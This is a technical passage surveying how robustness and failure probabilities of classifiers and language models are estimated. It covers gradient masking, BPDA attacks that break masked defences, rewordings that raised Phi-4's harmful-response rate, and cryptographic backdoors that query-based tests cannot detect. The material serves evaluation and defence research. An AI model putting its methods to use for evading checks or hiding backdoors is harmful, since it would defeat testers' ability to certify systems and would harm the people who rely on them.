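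Angell and colleagues avoid fitting a curve when they forecast the risk from unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

This assigns zero probability to a prompt riskier than the riskiest one tested. The forecasts matched the results when a random 30% of 7,725 prompts served as the test set and the other 70% as new prompts. But in such a split, the riskiest prompt overall is among the new prompts 70% of the time. The prompts were also 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so almost every request appeared in both groups. Forecasting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

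### Ordinary users and opponents

For ordinary use, these estimates are helpful if the tested prompts resemble the ones users will send. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would mean about 2,500 daily failures, and a developer can decide whether that is acceptable. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past usage or a small trial, and updating the forecast after release. A few hand-picked prompts are not enough, because the chance of failure can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewording.

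Direct sampling supported this finding. Across 100 requests, each sampled 100 times, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful response to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the riskiest rewordings. An opponent who can choose the wording can therefore cause failures more often than an average over ordinary prompts, or a forecast based on them, would suggest. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's responses. An opponent can also try repeatedly. If each response independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 is 63%.

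Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive after release. This would include an attacker's prompts, but each would have a tiny probability. If prompts are 30 tokens drawn uniformly from their models' vocabulary, each prompt has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. Even 10¹³⁰ harmful prompts would have a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is lower than the probability of the rarest events in any of these benchmarks.

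## How gradient masking misleads the estimates

CLEVER ordinarily errs because random sampling misses the steepest gradients. Under gradient masking, the sampled gradients are uninformative, even though the network still has adversarial examples. Masking became known for defeating gradient-based attacks, but it can also inflate a CLEVER score. Adaptive multilevel splitting has a similar problem when the classifier's scores are flat.

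### How gradients become useless

Rounding is the simplest cause of gradient masking. A layer that rounds every pixel to one of 256 values barely changes a picture, but its output is constant between jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every input. Backpropagation multiplies the rest of the gradient by this slope, which makes the whole product zero.

A saturated unit has the same effect. A sigmoid unit turns its input z into an output s = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with slope s(1 − s). When z is 17, the true slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1, so the calculated slope is 0.

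Saturation can happen without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax function, which rescales logits into probabilities, returned exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the training loss depends on the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, which was also 1 and 0, so the gradient was zero. A strong attack that followed this gradient left a ResNet-20 classifier with 64.4% accuracy, even when the attack could change every pixel by any amount. When the attack followed the gradient of the difference between the logits instead, accuracy fell to zero at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

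Other kinds of masking can leave the gradient large but misleading. Random layers change the gradient from one run to the next, and a defence that feeds its output back through a network many times can make the gradient vanish or explode. Training can also produce sharp bumps in the loss. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), the loss of masked networks rose steeply close to the input and then quickly fell, so an attack that followed the initial slope went the wrong way.

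An attack needs the gradient's direction, whereas CLEVER uses only its length. The same mask can therefore affect them differently:

| Cause | Effect on the gradient | Likely effect on the CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Zero almost everywhere | Too high |
| Saturated units | Zero or nearly zero | Too high |
| Random layers | Noisy | Lower |
| Many repeated passes | Vanishes or explodes | Too high or very low |
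| Sharp bumps near the input | Long, in a misleading direction | Lower |

Gomes measured an average gradient length of 0.74 for a masked network trained against a one-step attack, and 0.02 for a network trained against an iterative attack. These are gradients of the loss, whereas CLEVER uses gradients of the margin, but they suggest that bumps would lower a CLEVER score. Masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness when it shortens the gradient.

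### Masking in published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Their main tool was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network normally to get its output, but replaces the masking layer with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the layer h changes its input only slightly, the approximation can simply be "no change":

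gradient of f(h(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point h(x)

For randomised defences, the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. For defences with vanishing gradients, they rewrote the input in terms of other variables so that the search could avoid the calculation that made the gradients vanish.

One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it had kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the 47% of a network trained the same way without the encoding.

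Evaluation has since become more standardized. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed combination of complementary attacks with no settings for the tester to tune, and notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against it. But masking remains a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds no single procedure that handles deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems together. It describes a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, for which the evaluation software calculated the gradients incorrectly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds worst-case probes during training and reports weaknesses that standard evaluation had missed in both empirical and certified defences.

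### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow used rounding to build a counterexample to CLEVER. Take a vulnerable network f and round each input coordinate first:

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, rounding moves each pixel by less than 1/255, so f(h(x)) makes nearly the same predictions as f and has nearly the same adversarial examples. Yet every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero, except with probability zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then zero, the margin divided by it is infinite, and the cap reduces the score to the sampling radius. With the usual radius of 5, a CIFAR-10 image could get a safe distance of 5 when its nearest adversarial example is 0.2 away.

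CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase doesn't have one because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a share δ of each step, its slope is 1/δ, which is finite. As δ shrinks, the chance that CLEVER samples a point on any ramp approaches zero.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow. A sampled MNIST image has 784 pixels, and any one of them can land on a ramp. A standard run of 512,000 samples therefore makes about 4 × 10⁸ separate draws. If the network responds to every pixel, the chance of seeing any slope is

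1 − (1 − δ)^(784 × 512,000) ≈ 1 − exp(−4.0 × 10⁸ × δ)

Treating each pixel's position within a step as random is reasonable here, because points in a ball of radius 5 typically differ from the image by about 46 steps per pixel.

| Ramp share, δ | Slope on a ramp | Chance that a run sees any slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | Practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | Practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 98% |
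| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 33% |
| 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 10% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 0.4% |

Wider ramps lower the score instead of raising it. At δ = 0.2, the share in Goodfellow's illustration, each sampled image has about 157 pixels on ramps. The ℓ2 length of its gradient grows by a factor of about √5, which cuts the score by more than half. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a run's samples land on ramps about 400 times, and the ramps are so steep that they lower the score by a factor of tens of thousands, making it far too pessimistic but not unsafe.

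A ramp with a 10% chance of detection is about 10⁻¹² wide. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about 58,000 times the width of the ramp. Almost every such ramp falls between two of these numbers, so in 32-bit arithmetic the Lipschitz version usually turns back into the plain staircase. In 64-bit arithmetic, about 9,000 numbers fit on each ramp, so the example works as intended.

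### The argument from finite precision

Goodfellow also argued that CLEVER's conditions can never hold on a digital computer. Computers round every result, so any function that is not constant changes in jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER calculates gradients by backpropagation, not by comparing the outputs of neighbouring inputs. Backpropagation applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the network, so it can return a sensible gradient even though the outputs are rounded. This is a good answer for an ordinary ReLU network, but not for the saturated sigmoid, where backpropagation itself returns zero.

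They pointed out that CLEVER avoids the softmax saturation in the ballot classifiers because it uses logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 could saturate the softmax function, but it would leave the CLEVER score unchanged because the margin and its gradient would grow by the same factor. But using logits does not prevent sigmoid units inside the network from saturating, which was also part of the original objection.

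### CLEVER with a replacement gradient

Weng and colleagues agreed that CLEVER can't be used directly with the staircase, but replied that a network's designers, the score's intended users, can apply BPDA. For each sampled point x, the tester calculates h(x), finds the gradient of the original network at h(x), and records the gradient's length. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images, skipping any that it misclassified. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG at 75% quality. They used 200 batches of 1,024 points. The average ℓ2 scores were:

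| Competing class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Carlini–Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, the transformations lowered the CLEVER scores by 19% to 28%, so the scores did not falsely indicate extra robustness. This agrees with earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, who broke both transformations with BPDA. But the test gives no scores without BPDA, which would have shown how much the masking inflated them. It also gives only one attack distance for each competing class, so it does not compare the scores with attacks on each transformed network.

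BPDA also changes what the score measures. Suppose a layer rounds a single input down to the nearest 0.1, and the network's margin is 0.55 minus the rounded value. An input of 0.599 becomes 0.5, so its margin is 0.05. The replacement gradient has length 1, so CLEVER with BPDA gives a safe distance of 0.05. But an input of 0.600 becomes 0.6 and has a margin of −0.05, so the true distance is 0.001. The score is 50 times too large even though the gradient of the original network is exactly right.

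For ℓ∞ distance, subtracting the rounding step w from the score restores the bound, provided that the Lipschitz constant is correct over a slightly larger ball. This works because rounding can increase the change in a pixel by at most w. With 255 steps, w is only about 0.004, but 3-bit colour raises it to about 0.125, four times the common test radius of 8/255, so the corrected bound would usually be useless.

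If an attacker finds an adversarial example with BPDA, running the real network on it confirms the result, however crude the replacement gradient was. But when CLEVER uses BPDA, the replacement gradient goes directly into the score, and no later step checks it.

### Masking the tester does not know about

Weng and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that BPDA meant the concerns could be "safely eliminated". Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knew what was hiding the gradients and could remove it. He still objected that CLEVER fails silently, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients are masked. The reply contains no method for detecting this failure. Huang and colleagues cite Goodfellow's argument in their survey when they describe CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

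A network's designer can remove a known rounding layer, but an outside auditor might not know the layer exists, and masking learned in training has no separate layer to replace. Weng and colleagues argue that sampling many random points is likely to escape a masked area around the original input. This is plausible if the masking is local, but sampling does not help if units are saturated throughout most of the ball, as may have happened with the bounded ReLU network on MNIST in their first experiments.

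### Effects on probability estimators

Masked gradients do not affect direct sampling or plain splitting, because neither method uses gradients. Rounding the input to 255 steps still leaves an enormous number of different rounded images in a typical perturbation ball, and their scores generally differ. Both methods can still miss small adversarial regions, whether or not gradients are masked.

Splitting fails when the scores are flat. Two of the marks that Mahmood and colleagues examined had logit margins of 97.8 and 36.6, so the second was much closer to a misclassification. If a tester calculated the failure score from 32-bit probabilities instead of logits, both marks would score exactly −1. In a two-class problem, the score rounds to −1 at any margin above about 17, or above about 10 if a remote interface rounds its probabilities to four decimal places.

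Suppose that all 10,000 samples score −1. Webb and colleagues' algorithm sets the next level at the score of the 1,000th-best sample, which is −1. Every sample reaches that level, so the estimate is multiplied by 1 and the next round starts at the same level. The level cannot rise until at least 1,000 samples score above −1 at the same time. If the classifier returns only labels, the score has only two values, so all 1,000 would have to be failures. The tester can see from the lack of progress that something is wrong.

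The last-particle test of Tit and colleagues can fail less visibly, because it certifies a network after a set number of replacements. If both of its samples are stuck at −1, each replacement still counts even though the level has not risen. With a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰, the test would almost certainly certify a network with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

If some samples lie above the plateau, the tester can set the next level at the lowest of their scores and use the fraction of samples above the plateau as the first factor. But if only one perturbation in a million lies above the plateau, 10,000 draws have a 1% chance of including one, and estimating the first factor is as difficult as estimating a rare failure by direct sampling. If the tester can get the logits, using them usually solves the problem.

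The gradient-guided samplers that Tit and colleagues later introduced are also vulnerable to masked gradients. When the gradient is zero, their proposal becomes an undirected random step, so a tester who still made only about 10 moves per stage would probably get far too low an estimate.

Masking can also mislead importance sampling around a known adversarial example, by preventing the attack from finding the nearest one.

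### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest masking, though they warn that the list may not catch every case:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack fails on some inputs even with no limit on the perturbation.
- A larger perturbation limit does not increase the success rate.
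- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 points, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

The ballot classifiers showed two of these signs. Under the attack that followed the loss, the ResNet-20 with 64.4% accuracy at unlimited perturbation had 16.8% at 4/255, so the attack succeeded less often when larger perturbations were allowed.

The last sign suggests a check on CLEVER that takes little extra computation. Calculating a gradient also produces the class scores, so the tester can look at the prediction at every sampled point. If any point closer to the original image than the CLEVER score has a different prediction from that image, the score is wrong. Wang, Webb and Rainforth's normally trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 42% of images under uniform noise with an ℓ2 length of about 3. On a network like this, the check would probably expose many false scores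 of 5. It would not expose a false score on an image whose adversarial examples are close but rare.

A score exactly equal to the sampling radius may mean that the network really is robust to that distance, or that the sampled gradients were all near zero. Recording how many gradients are exactly zero helps to tell these cases apart.

Another check compares the gradient with measured changes in the output. *DRIFT* (2025) applies this to a defence for image classifiers. For a random direction v and a small step η, it compares the slope from backpropagation with

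( loss at x + ηv − loss at x − ηv ) / (2η)

Backpropagation would return a gradient of zero on Goodfellow's staircase. But with η = 0.01 and a 784-pixel image, about 114 pixels would cross a step between the two measurements, so the output would normally change and reveal the gradient masking.

*DRIFT* reports a typical gradient length of 1.67 and a mismatch between the two slopes of about 0.001 to 0.01, which it takes as evidence against masking. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 dimensions, so a gradient of that length has a slope of only about 0.004 along a typical random direction. Unless the mismatch is a proportion of the slope, it is about as large as the slope it is meant to check.

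Replacing the gradient with random noise is a more direct test. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images to remove adversarial perturbations. The attack did about as well with noise as with the defence's own gradient, which suggests that the gradient contained little useful information.

Finding no warning sign of gradient masking is weaker evidence than finding one. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector did not mask its gradients, because attacks that used them had strong effects while attacks transferred from another model had almost none. But transferred attacks can also fail because the two models are too different. The study did not run the full AutoAttack suite or attacks that query the detector directly, and leaves both to future work.

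Gomes proposed measuring the degree of masking instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. One metric is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and an iterative attack. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A related metric, called PGD collinearity, measures how much an iterative attack changes direction between steps. A third compares the network's output with a straight-line prediction from its gradient. The results for five CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, show how the first metric works:

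| Training method | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, iterative attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| One-step attack, radius 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Iterative attack, radius 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

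Gomes identified two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, as masked. The iterative attack in the table overstated their robustness, but their cosine similarities were clearly below the 0.65 to 0.77 of the other nine published defences in the study.

A low value does not prove masking, because the ordinary network scored as low as the worst masked one. The metric is useful mainly when a network already appears robust. Testers also need a reference value from a robust network of the same design. The metric cannot measure the masking in Goodfellow's staircase, because a gradient of zero has no direction to compare.

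## Why small adversarial regions escape sampling

Random sampling can miss a network's adversarial examples even when the network's scores and gradients are informative, because those examples may fill too little of the perturbation ball for any practical number of draws to hit one. This happens even with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat.

### A flat boundary in high dimensions

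Suppose a tester draws perturbations uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, and a linear classifier's boundary passes at a distance tε from x₀. Every perturbation beyond the boundary changes the prediction, so the failure probability q is the share of the ball's volume on the far side. A flat slice through the ball at a distance uε from its centre is a ball with one dimension fewer and a radius of ε√(1 − u²). Adding up the slices beyond the boundary gives

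q = C ∫ (from t to 1) (1 − u²)^((d−1)/2) du, where C = Γ(d/2 + 1) / (√π · Γ((d + 1)/2))

The constant C makes the shares of the whole ball add up to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With the boundary halfway to the edge of the ball (t = 1/2), the results are:

| Input | Dimensions, d | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 2 | 20% |
| MNIST image | 784 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
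| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁶ |

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) uses a simpler upper bound on the same kind of volume. For a flat boundary, the bound is ½(1 − t²)^(d/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³, about 40 times the exact value.

The probability is so small because a random perturbation's component along any one direction is typically about 1/55 of the perturbation's length, so a boundary at half the radius is about 28 standard deviations away.

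Webb and colleagues used a threshold of exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in their last experiment. With that threshold, splitting would report zero for the linear CIFAR-10 classifier whenever the boundary was further away than about 38% of the ball's radius. An attacker would need only one gradient query, because the gradient of a linear classifier gives the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. CLEVER would give exactly the right distance, ε/2, because every sampled gradient is the same.

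### Random noise and worst-case noise

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a prediction with the distance needed in a random direction. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, if the nearest adversarial example is at distance r from the input, the distance in a random direction is typically about √d · r. If the boundary is at half the ball's radius, a typical random direction in 3,072 dimensions reaches it only at about 28 times the ball's radius.

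They also considered perturbations that an opponent can choose freely within a random subspace of m dimensions. The distance needed is then about √(d/m) · r. If m is 1% of d, this is only 10r, so an opponent with a little control over mostly random noise is much more dangerous than noise alone.

Fawzi and colleagues extended these results to boundaries that curve only slightly. For a single random direction and a CIFAR-10 image, their condition guarantees the result when the boundary's radius of curvature is more than 15,000 times its distance from the image, but the result may also hold for more strongly curved boundaries. On four image classifiers, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/m) · r, for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. These averages don't include single random directions, where the curvature condition is strictest.

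The shape of the ball also matters. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball. They found that for a linear classifier with weights w, the ratio between the random and worst-case distances is roughly ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio is 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel value and √d if it weights them all equally. If the boundary's ℓ∞ distance from a CIFAR-10 image is half the ball's radius, the failure probability is 25% for the single-value classifier and about 10⁻⁵⁴⁷ for the equal-weight one.

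With one fitted constant, the predictions closely matched measurements on 200 ImageNet images with the VGG-19 classifier. But the measurements were at a failure rate of 1.5%. A boundary that looks flat at that rate may bend further out, so the match is little evidence for a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁹⁴ on a real network.

### Regions that the failure score leads to

A linear classifier's failure score rises steadily towards the boundary, so adaptive multilevel splitting can follow it. With ρ = 0.1, a run needs 194 levels to reach a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. Webb and colleagues usually use 10 million score queries per level, so the run would need 1.9 billion queries, which would take about 67 days at 0.003 seconds each. In the ideal case, the estimate's relative error would be about 42%.

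Webb and colleagues' threshold would stop this run too early, but a tester could set it to 10⁻²⁰⁰ instead, a fix that direct sampling doesn't allow. The only difficulty would then be the amount of computation, as long as the samples mix well.

Splitting cannot guide samples toward an adversarial region if the score is flat until very close to it. For classifier A in the two-dimensional example, the steep area around the failing disc fills 0.09% of the ball, so about nine of 10,000 random draws land there. In 784 dimensions, a steep area of the same relative radius would fill about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁴ of the ball. Lowering the threshold would not help, because scores outside the steep area give no information about where it is.

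### Why no query-based test can find a hidden region

A short proof shows that the problem affects every test that learns about a classifier only through queries. Start with a classifier f that has no adversarial examples in the ball. Pick a point z uniformly at random from the ball, and alter f only within a distance r of z, so that the prediction changes at z. Any given point x is inside the altered region only if z is within r of x. The chance of this is at most

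μ = (r/ε)^d

which is also the most that the region can fill of the ball, since part of it may stick out. The tester makes N queries. Each may depend on the earlier answers, and each may return a label, scores and a gradient.

1. Run the test on f, with any random choices fixed in advance. This produces queries x₁, …, x_N, none of which depends on z.
2. Run the same test on the altered classifier. The first query is again x₁. If x₁ is outside the altered region, the answer is the same as before, so the second query is again x₂, and so on.
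3. The two runs can therefore differ only if at least one of x₁, …, x_N is inside the region. Each is inside with probability at most μ, so the chance that any of them is inside is at most Nμ.

If no query lands in the region, the test gives the same result for both classifiers. So a test that labels f robust 99% of the time must label the altered classifier robust at least 99% − Nμ of the time. If d = 784 and the region is a tenth as wide as the ball, μ is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴.

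A limit on the classifier's steepness helps less than one might expect. Suppose the tester knows that the margin never changes faster than L, and that f has a margin of g everywhere in the ball. The altered classifier can have the margin

min( g , L‖x − z‖ )

This margin respects the limit and falls to zero at z, which counts as a failure. Making the region very slightly wider gives the failures a positive volume. The altered region has a radius of g/L, so a test with a chance P of finding it needs at least

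N ≥ P · (εL/g)^d

queries. For d = 784, the last factor takes these values:

| g/L, as a share of the ball's radius | (εL/g)^d |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10²³⁶ |
| 0.9 | 7.5 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.99 | 2,600 |

In the third row, the Lipschitz bound rules out any adversarial example within 90% of the radius. Searching the remaining shell is still hopeless, because it contains nearly all of the ball's volume. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the Lipschitz constant L is itself hard to compute for a ReLU network.

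The proof assumes that the position of the region is independent of the test and that the classifier behaves exactly as before outside the region. The Lipschitz version also assumes that the original margin is the same throughout the ball, so the margin does not help locate the region. The bound does not apply to a verifier that reads the network's weights, and a tester with a good reason to look in a particular place may do better than the bound suggests. It does apply to gradient-based attacks, because they also get their information from queries. The proof rules out a query-based test that works for every classifier, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces hidden regions.

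Other researchers have studied related limits. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) considers how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function to within a guaranteed error. Its lower bounds use packing numbers, which count how many small balls fit into a region without overlapping. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a minimum number of queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one with full access to the network. This minimum depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which measures how uncertain their position is.

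*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines when an outside party can certify a classifier's robustness from label queries. Estimating an ordinary error rate to within an error of *a* takes about 1/*a*² queries for any classifier. No fixed number of queries is enough to estimate adversarial robustness for every classifier, because the queries can miss small adversarial regions.

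### Backdoors that queries cannot detect

Someone who plants a hidden region in a network knows where it is. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to the result of any training procedure, so that anyone with a secret key can change the classification of any input by perturbing it slightly. Without the key, no efficient test that only queries the classifier can distinguish it from an honestly trained one, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

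Suppose the honest network has no adversarial examples, while the backdoored network has one near every input. An efficient estimator must still give practically the same results for both, because a reliable difference could be used to detect the backdoor. Drawing more samples does not help unless their number grows beyond what any efficient algorithm can handle. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help either, since the theorem also guarantees that no one can use them to make new ones.

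The theorem covers queries that return labels, so it applies directly to counting failures and to PROVERO. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that even someone who can read the backdoored network's code cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses scores, but it still has to find failures before it can return a positive estimate. If the original network has no failures, the method will therefore return zero for the backdoored network.

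CLEVER needs a separate argument because its score depends on gradients, not on finding a failure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect a backdoor in two kinds of network with one hidden layer, even with all the weights and the training data. Their proof requires stronger assumptions, namely that certain lattice and graph problems are hard. CLEVER is an efficient calculation on the weights, so under these assumptions its scores cannot reveal such backdoors.

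Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally good adversarial examples for these one-hidden-layer networks. In one of the two cases, someone without the key can efficiently find better ones than the key holder, so the network was vulnerable regardless of its undetectable backdoor.

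Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a class of deep networks, where even an observer with unlimited computation could hardly distinguish an honest network from a backdoored one. However, their backdoor makes distant inputs produce unusually similar outputs, the opposite of the problem here. They also describe a 2024 extension of the 2022 work to a class of neural networks and language models. The extension relies on cryptographic tools that are still far from practical.

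None of these theorems rules out formal verification, because an exact verifier may take exponential time. A tester can also avoid the problem by changing the classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, which prevents hidden adversarial regions close to the input.

### How large the adversarial regions of trained networks are

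Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested how closely trained image classifiers resemble the flat case. For a flat boundary and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the failure probability q determines the distance to the nearest error:

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% failure rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away.

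For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, used it to predict the distance to the nearest error, and compared that with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. The two distances were close for most images on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The largest difference was in a network trained against attacks, where the errors were further away than predicted. In the two-dimensional slices they plotted, errors from random noise and errors from attacks belonged to the same connected region. These results suggest that splitting can reach the kind of region that attacks usually find.

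Direct sampling that finds no failures reveals little about the distance to the decision boundary. If a million samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on q is 3 × 10⁻⁶. By the same formula, a flat boundary would then be at least 4.5σ away, which is 8% of the typical length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image. A million times as many samples without a failure would raise this only to 12%.

Earlier measurements suggest that some adversarial regions are thinner than a flat boundary would make them. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each adversarial example in a set. For most of the examples, the classifier labeled most of the points correctly. If the boundary were flat, it would have misclassified at least half of them, because the hypercube is symmetric around the adversarial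 example. The boundary must therefore have curved around many of these examples.

A region that fills a noticeable share of the noise distribution cannot be far from typical noisy images. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to every classifier, to show that if noise causes errors with probability q, at least half of the noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(q) of an error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for a synthetic dataset, where a small constant error rate guarantees errors within a distance of order 1/√d. We can learn little from either result about a region whose probability is negligible.

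Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained models under both random noise and attack. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Predictions correct under noise | Images with a failure probability of at most 1% | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0% |
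| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Against attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

The two noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack column covers all test images. For the network trained against attacks, about 55% of the images it classified correctly without noise were still classified correctly under attack.

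AutoAttack succeeded on every image for the ordinary network. If the attack used the same radius as the noise, then about 90% of the correctly classified images had an adversarial example even though the network misclassified at most 1% of the ball around each one. Training with noise shrank the adversarial regions further but did not remove them. The last two networks differ by only half a percentage point under noise, so a tester who relied on noise alone would miss the large difference in their resistance to attack.

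Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at random noise, because training against attacks already gives strong results under noise. Training against noise does not give similarly strong results under attacks. However, training against attacks lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points in this case.

A 1% cut-off doesn't show how far below 1% the failure probabilities are, but a rough calculation suggests that very small values are common. In the original CLEVER experiments, the attack on the ordinary seven-layer CIFAR-10 network found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of about 0.2. If the boundary at that distance were flat and depended about equally on every pixel value, uniform noise of radius 0.03 would cross it with a probability of about 10⁻³¹.

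All of this evidence comes from adversarial examples that noise or an attack found. It shows that many real regions are small but reachable, though not how many networks also contain regions that no search has reached.

### When a negligible region is harmless

Webb and colleagues reply that many applications have to deal with chance failures and can accept some risk. In their example, a manufacturer has to decide whether an imperfect network for recognising objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle is safe enough to use. Wang and colleagues add that a probability can also describe the risk from an unsophisticated attacker who just tries random noise.

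A negligible probability is correct for failures of this kind. Suppose a billion cameras each took a thousand pictures a second for the age of the universe, and each picture had the linear classifier's failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. The expected number of failures would be less than 10⁻¹⁶⁴.

The tester still has to know that the probability is this small. If a hidden region is possible, the bound from a million random draws with no failures still allows up to 3,000 failures a day for a classifier that processes a billion pictures a day.

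The noise in the test also has to resemble the noise in use. Suppose the noise in use is a change in brightness, which shifts every pixel value by the same amount. If the linear classifier's boundary is perpendicular to that shift, and the shift is uniformly distributed from one edge of the ball to the other, the classifier fails 25% of the time. Under uniform noise throughout the same ball, its failure probability is still 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴.

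## When sampling does give a worst-case guarantee

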